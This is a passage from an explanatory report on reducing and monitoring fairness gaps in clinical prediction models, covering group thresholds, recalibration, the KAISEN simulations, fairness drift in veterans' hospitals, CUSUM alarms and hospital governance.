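Every group did better, so this is not levelling down. But by these counts, the largest gap fell from 28 points to 20, not from 50 to 26. The researchers averaged three training runs, which may explain the difference. The result also depends on very few patients. If the new model had missed one more of the eight lesions in younger men, the gap would have been 32 points, wider than with standard training.

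For glaucoma, the reported gap fell from 41 points to 31, and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. In the published counts, the model missed slightly fewer cases in each of the eight groups, but the gap calculated from those counts rose from 30 points to 32. The model still missed 521 of 721 cases, or 72%.

The researchers then tested the skin models on about 12,000 images from another collection. The gap there was 15 points with the new method and 23 with standard training, which is encouraging after the results of Yang and colleagues. The new method no longer had a higher AUROC, at 0.76 compared with 0.77 for standard training. This test did not include reweighting, so it is unclear whether that simpler method would have done as well.

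## Reducing gaps after training: thresholds, recalibration and monitoring

A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but it can adjust the model's scores or how they are used, which researchers call post-processing. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, describes this approach as often appropriate when the model is fixed, as a vendor's model is. The hospital can set a separate threshold for one group, correct that group's risk estimates, withhold some scores, or change how staff work with the model.

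### A lower threshold for one group

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in group B are ill and the model flags 70 of them. A lower threshold would flag 80 of the 100 but would add 60 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients, six for each extra ill patient flagged. The table shows when this trade-off is worthwhile.

| Risk at which clinicians would act | False alarms they accept per case | Change in net benefit, per 1,000 patients |
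|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +6.8 |
| 10% | 9 | +3.3 |
| 14.3% | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −5.0 |

The lower threshold is worth using if clinicians would act on a risk of about 14% or less. Six needless tests per case found may be acceptable for a blood test but not for a biopsy. Following up the 70 newly flagged patients also takes staff time that other patients might need more.

This does not yet justify a separate threshold for group B. Ten of the 70 newly flagged patients are ill, so their average risk is 14%. If the hospital acts at 10% and the scores are correct, it should flag such patients in every group. If the scores are too low in group B, so that a true risk of 14% appears as 8%, a lower threshold for group B corrects for the error. But if the hospital acts at 20% and the scores are correct, the change gives extra care to group B patients with a 14% risk but not to group A patients with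 the same risk.

The hospital could also close the gap by raising group A's threshold until the model misses more ill patients there, which is levelling down.

### Recalibration within a group

Recalibration adjusts a group's scores to match how often its patients turn out to be ill. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers for each group, *a* and *b*, using recent patients with known outcomes:

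new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). As long as *b* is positive, patients within the group stay in the same order and the group's AUROC does not change. Recalibration therefore cannot help the model tell ill patients from healthy ones within the group. It only moves patients across the threshold, in a direction that depends on whether their scores were too high or too low.

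Suppose a model overestimates risk in group B and the hospital flags patients at 10% or more.

| Original score | True risk | Patients | Ill | Flagged before | Flagged after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 500 | 10 | No | No |
| 12% | 8% | 250 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 28% | 250 | 70 | Yes | Yes |

Every score is now correct, but sensitivity in group B has fallen from 90% to 70%. If sensitivity in group A is 85%, group B has gone from 5 points above group A to 15 points below it. The decisions are still better by the hospital's own standard, because flagging the middle row produced 11.5 false alarms per case and the limit at a 10% threshold is nine.

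Recalibration does not change scores that are already correct. The model that missed ill patients more often in the older group because of that group's case mix was perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating it would leave the gap in place.

### The KAISEN tests

In July 2026, *KAISEN* compared the two remedies on synthetic patients. It simulated 16 diseases in three cohorts each, giving 48 runs of 12,000 patients, and measured the equalized-odds gap between patients with different types of insurance. It chose the thresholds on one part of the data, requiring overall accuracy to stay at 96% or more of its original value, and measured the results on another part.

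| | Original model | Recalibrated | Recalibrated, with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 51 points | 52 points | 22 points |
| Runs in which the gap shrank | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Average calibration error | 6.4 points | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |

Recalibration widened the gap in 28 runs and left it unchanged in one, although it improved calibration in 33. A hospital that checked only calibration would have counted recalibration as a success. Group thresholds did much better because the developers chose them to minimise the same gap they then measured, but a gap of 22 points remained. The developers also built the disparities into the data, so the results do not show how much improvement a real hospital could expect.

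*KAISEN* also includes a diagnostic meant to identify whether the model or the labels caused a gap. It alters the columns that may stand in for group membership, such as those affected by access to care, and records how much the predictions change. It also measures how often the predictions disagree with the labels. When the developers supplied the right columns, the diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases.

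The diagnostic then received unrelated columns in 48 runs where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs, attributed the disparity to the labels in 12 and never identified the model. Nothing in the output showed that it had failed. When both the model and the labels were at fault, it identified the model in 21 runs and the labels in 27, but never both. A hospital should therefore choose the columns before the test, on clinical grounds, and publish them with the result.

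### Threshold changes on real records

New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, tested threshold changes on two models in its health records. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (2025), Mackin, Major and colleagues examined a model that predicts urgent visits for asthma and another that predicts unplanned readmission. The researchers compared each model's missed cases by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest gaps were by race and ethnicity for the asthma model and by insurance for the readmission model.

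To succeed in the test, a method had to bring every group's gap in missed cases below 5 percentage points, reduce accuracy by less than 10%, and change the number of alerts by less than 20%. Group thresholds met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not. Reject option classification changes decisions only for patients whose scores lie near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group, as *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* explains. The test is encouraging for hospitals with few resources because the model did not need retraining. However, it measured predictions and alerts, so it cannot show whether patients became healthier.

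*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested separate thresholds for each group on eight datasets, seven of them from outside health care. The thresholds narrowed the gap in flag rates between groups in nine of the 14 cases where it initially exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it was initially below 5 points. The other five large gaps also narrowed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. A hospital should do both, and should probably leave small gaps alone.

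Equalising flag rates also does not correct a flawed label. In that study's health dataset, the label was how much care people used, which has the same flaw as the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

Narla also noticed that the software gave different answers on identical runs, because it reaches its fairness target by choosing at random between thresholds for some patients. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable, but two patients with the same score in the same group could still get different decisions, which few doctors would be comfortable explaining to a patient. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem but match the groups less exactly.

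Accuracy is a poor guide to whether any of these methods has worked. If one baby in ten has a low birth weight, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate but misses every low-weight baby. *Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) compared six fairness methods and found that they improved accuracy but lowered sensitivity for Black patients.

### Withholding scores and changing the workflow

A hospital can withhold model scores that it considers unreliable and leave those decisions to clinicians. Suppose the model flags 70 of 100 ill patients in group B. The hospital then withholds scores for a subset that includes 30 of the 100, only seven of whom the model had flagged. Measured sensitivity rises from 70% to 90% (63 of the remaining 70), although no patient is better off yet. The change helps only if clinicians find more than seven of those 30 without the score.

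A study that measures errors only on the cases a model still scores can easily overlook the patients whose scores are withheld. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a general machine-learning study of models that withhold predictions after an alarm, switches to a separate measure of risk once they start doing so. A hospital should also report the share of *all* ill patients found, and how often it withholds scores in each group. Otherwise it could improve the model's measured performance by excluding the patients the model serves worst.

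Changing the workflow sometimes helps patients whom changing the threshold cannot. At Michigan, for example, many patients developed sepsis before the Epic model had the blood count it needs, and faster tests would help them. A hospital can also let nurses refer patients whom the model did not flag. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, advises hospitals to check before deployment that the local workflow can handle a model's output.

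### Objections to treating patients differently by group

The most serious ethical objection to group thresholds is that two patients with the same risk may get different care because of their race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes a family of fairness principles, called blinding, that limit the effect of group membership on decisions. Group thresholds openly violate these principles and also conflict with the movement to remove race from clinical formulas.

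The argument that separate thresholds treat equal risks equally depends on whether the scores are correct. If a score of 8% means a true risk of 8% in group A but 14% in group B, a single threshold treats patients with the same risk differently, and a lower threshold for group B corrects this. If the scores are correct in both groups, the argument fails, and a hospital would have to defend the lower threshold on other grounds, such as labels that undercount illness in group B or a past denial of care. Those may be good reasons, but they need evidence beyond the scores.

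In either case, the hospital must know each patient's group at the moment of care, and many records lack this information or have it wrong. A patient of mixed race may fall under two thresholds. A hospital can sometimes avoid these problems by basing the threshold on the cause of the error. Lotter's separate thresholds for bedside and standing X-rays, for example, reduced a racial gap without using race.

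Guidance on race-conscious tools is divided. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a scoping review from October 2026, includes two articles that favour these tools in countries where health patterns differ by race and ethnicity.

US law on group thresholds is also unsettled. The nondiscrimination rule for decision tools (45 CFR 92.210) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination but does not mention such thresholds. A race-specific threshold could be seen as such an effort or as discrimination itself, so a hospital needs legal advice before using one. *KAISEN*'s developers, whose own results favour group thresholds, say these thresholds need explicit legal, ethical and clinical governance.

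### How gaps change after deployment

A model can become less fair even if nobody alters it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Researchers call this fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied it in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured them every three months from 2014 to 2023. They also tested versions recalibrated for the whole population whenever overall calibration worsened. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

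| Gap between groups | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for pneumonia, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy for readmission, women and men | Widened | Returned nearly to its initial size |
| Accuracy for death, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Calibration for pneumonia, women and men | Narrowed | Wider than in the original model in later years |

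The last row shows that a gap can narrow because one group's results get worse. Calibration stayed stable for women but worsened for men, which made the two groups more alike. Recalibration helped men more, probably because they accounted for ten times as many operations, and this kept the gap open. Judged by the gap alone, the model that was not recalibrated looks fairer. Monitoring therefore has to track each group's results as well as the difference between them.

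The study was exploratory. It had too few patients to follow racial groups other than Black and White, and the estimates for women were imprecise. It also did not test recalibration within groups, which might have closed some of the gaps that remained after whole-population updates.

Sudden changes are easier to notice. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. The hospital then temporarily disabled it.

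### Setting an alarm

One way to monitor a gap is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The hospital measures the gap in each successive batch of patients and keeps a running total of the excess:

new total = old total + gap − usual gap − slack (or zero, if that is negative)

The alarm goes off when the running total of the gap's excess over its usual level, less a small slack for each batch, reaches a set level. Suppose the usual gap is 10 points, the slack is 0.5 and the alarm level is 15. If the gap rises to 15 points and stays there, the total grows by 4.5 with each batch and passes 15 at the fourth. A single bad batch with a gap of 20 points adds only 9.5, and the total then falls gradually once the gap returns to 10.

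*KAISEN* tested three alarm levels, each a multiple of the gap's normal fluctuation. The tests used simulated data, with batches of 1,200 patients and a large, artificial worsening for patients with Medicaid or no insurance.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | Batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 10 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 21 |
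| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 52 |

A stricter alarm wastes less staff time but exposes more patients to a faulty model. At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm level that suits one hospital may therefore fail at another, so each hospital needs to set it with its own data. At a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, even a delay of 3,000 patients would last three years.

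This kind of alarm detects change, so a gap that was large from the first day never triggers it. Narla's monitor adds up any excess over a fixed limit of 10 points (plus one point of slack), so it catches models that were never acceptable. A hospital can run both, but both need outcomes, such as readmissions, which arrive weeks after the scores, and errors in the labels affect both.

After an alarm, someone must decide whether to switch the model off. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, researchers and policymakers have yet to settle whether and when a change in fairness justifies a pause. The hospital can reuse the minimum it set before deployment, pausing the model if a group's results fall below it and otherwise investigating while the model stays on.

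### Who is responsible

*When Innovation Leaves People Behind* divides responsibility among developers, who should supply representative evidence; regulators, who should examine results by group; and the organisations that buy and run the tools. In practice, only the hospital using a tool sees what happens to its patients.

In the November 2026 recommendations, Runquist therefore addresses the leaders who decide which AI tools a US health system buys, installs and monitors. Runquist recommends that they set up governance before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical workflows and make disparities visible. The recommendations assign specific decisions to specific leadership roles and include a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model. The contract clauses will matter more from 28 December 2026, when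 federal certification stops requiring vendors to disclose how they tested their predictive tools.

The recommendations are based on existing frameworks, and Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. A hospital that follows the recommendations closely could still overlook older patients or speakers of other languages.

Large hospitals can build such processes themselves. NewYork-Presbyterian created a formal bias assessment in 2022 for staff who develop and evaluate algorithms, according to its *Dalio Center for Health Justice*. Smaller hospitals rarely have such staff, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which mainly treat poor and uninsured patients.

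*Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a similar approach in three phases for health systems with few resources. In the first phase, the hospital records what the model is for, what it must not be used for, how risky it is and who is accountable. In the second, the hospital adds a defined way for staff to override the model and reports one safety measure by patient group, such as how often the model rates urgent cases as less urgent than they are. In the third, it adds detailed logs tied to each version of the model.

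The first phase costs little, and the named person should also receive any alarms. The second is harder for a small hospital, which has few ill patients in each group unless it pools data with others. Outside money would also help. New York City's *CERCA program evaluation* reports that the city's coalition against race-based algorithms raised more than $3 million to help safety-net hospitals evaluate the algorithms' effects. A one-off evaluation would not have caught the drift in the veterans' hospitals, so a hospital also needs a budget to repeat the measurements every year the model is in use.
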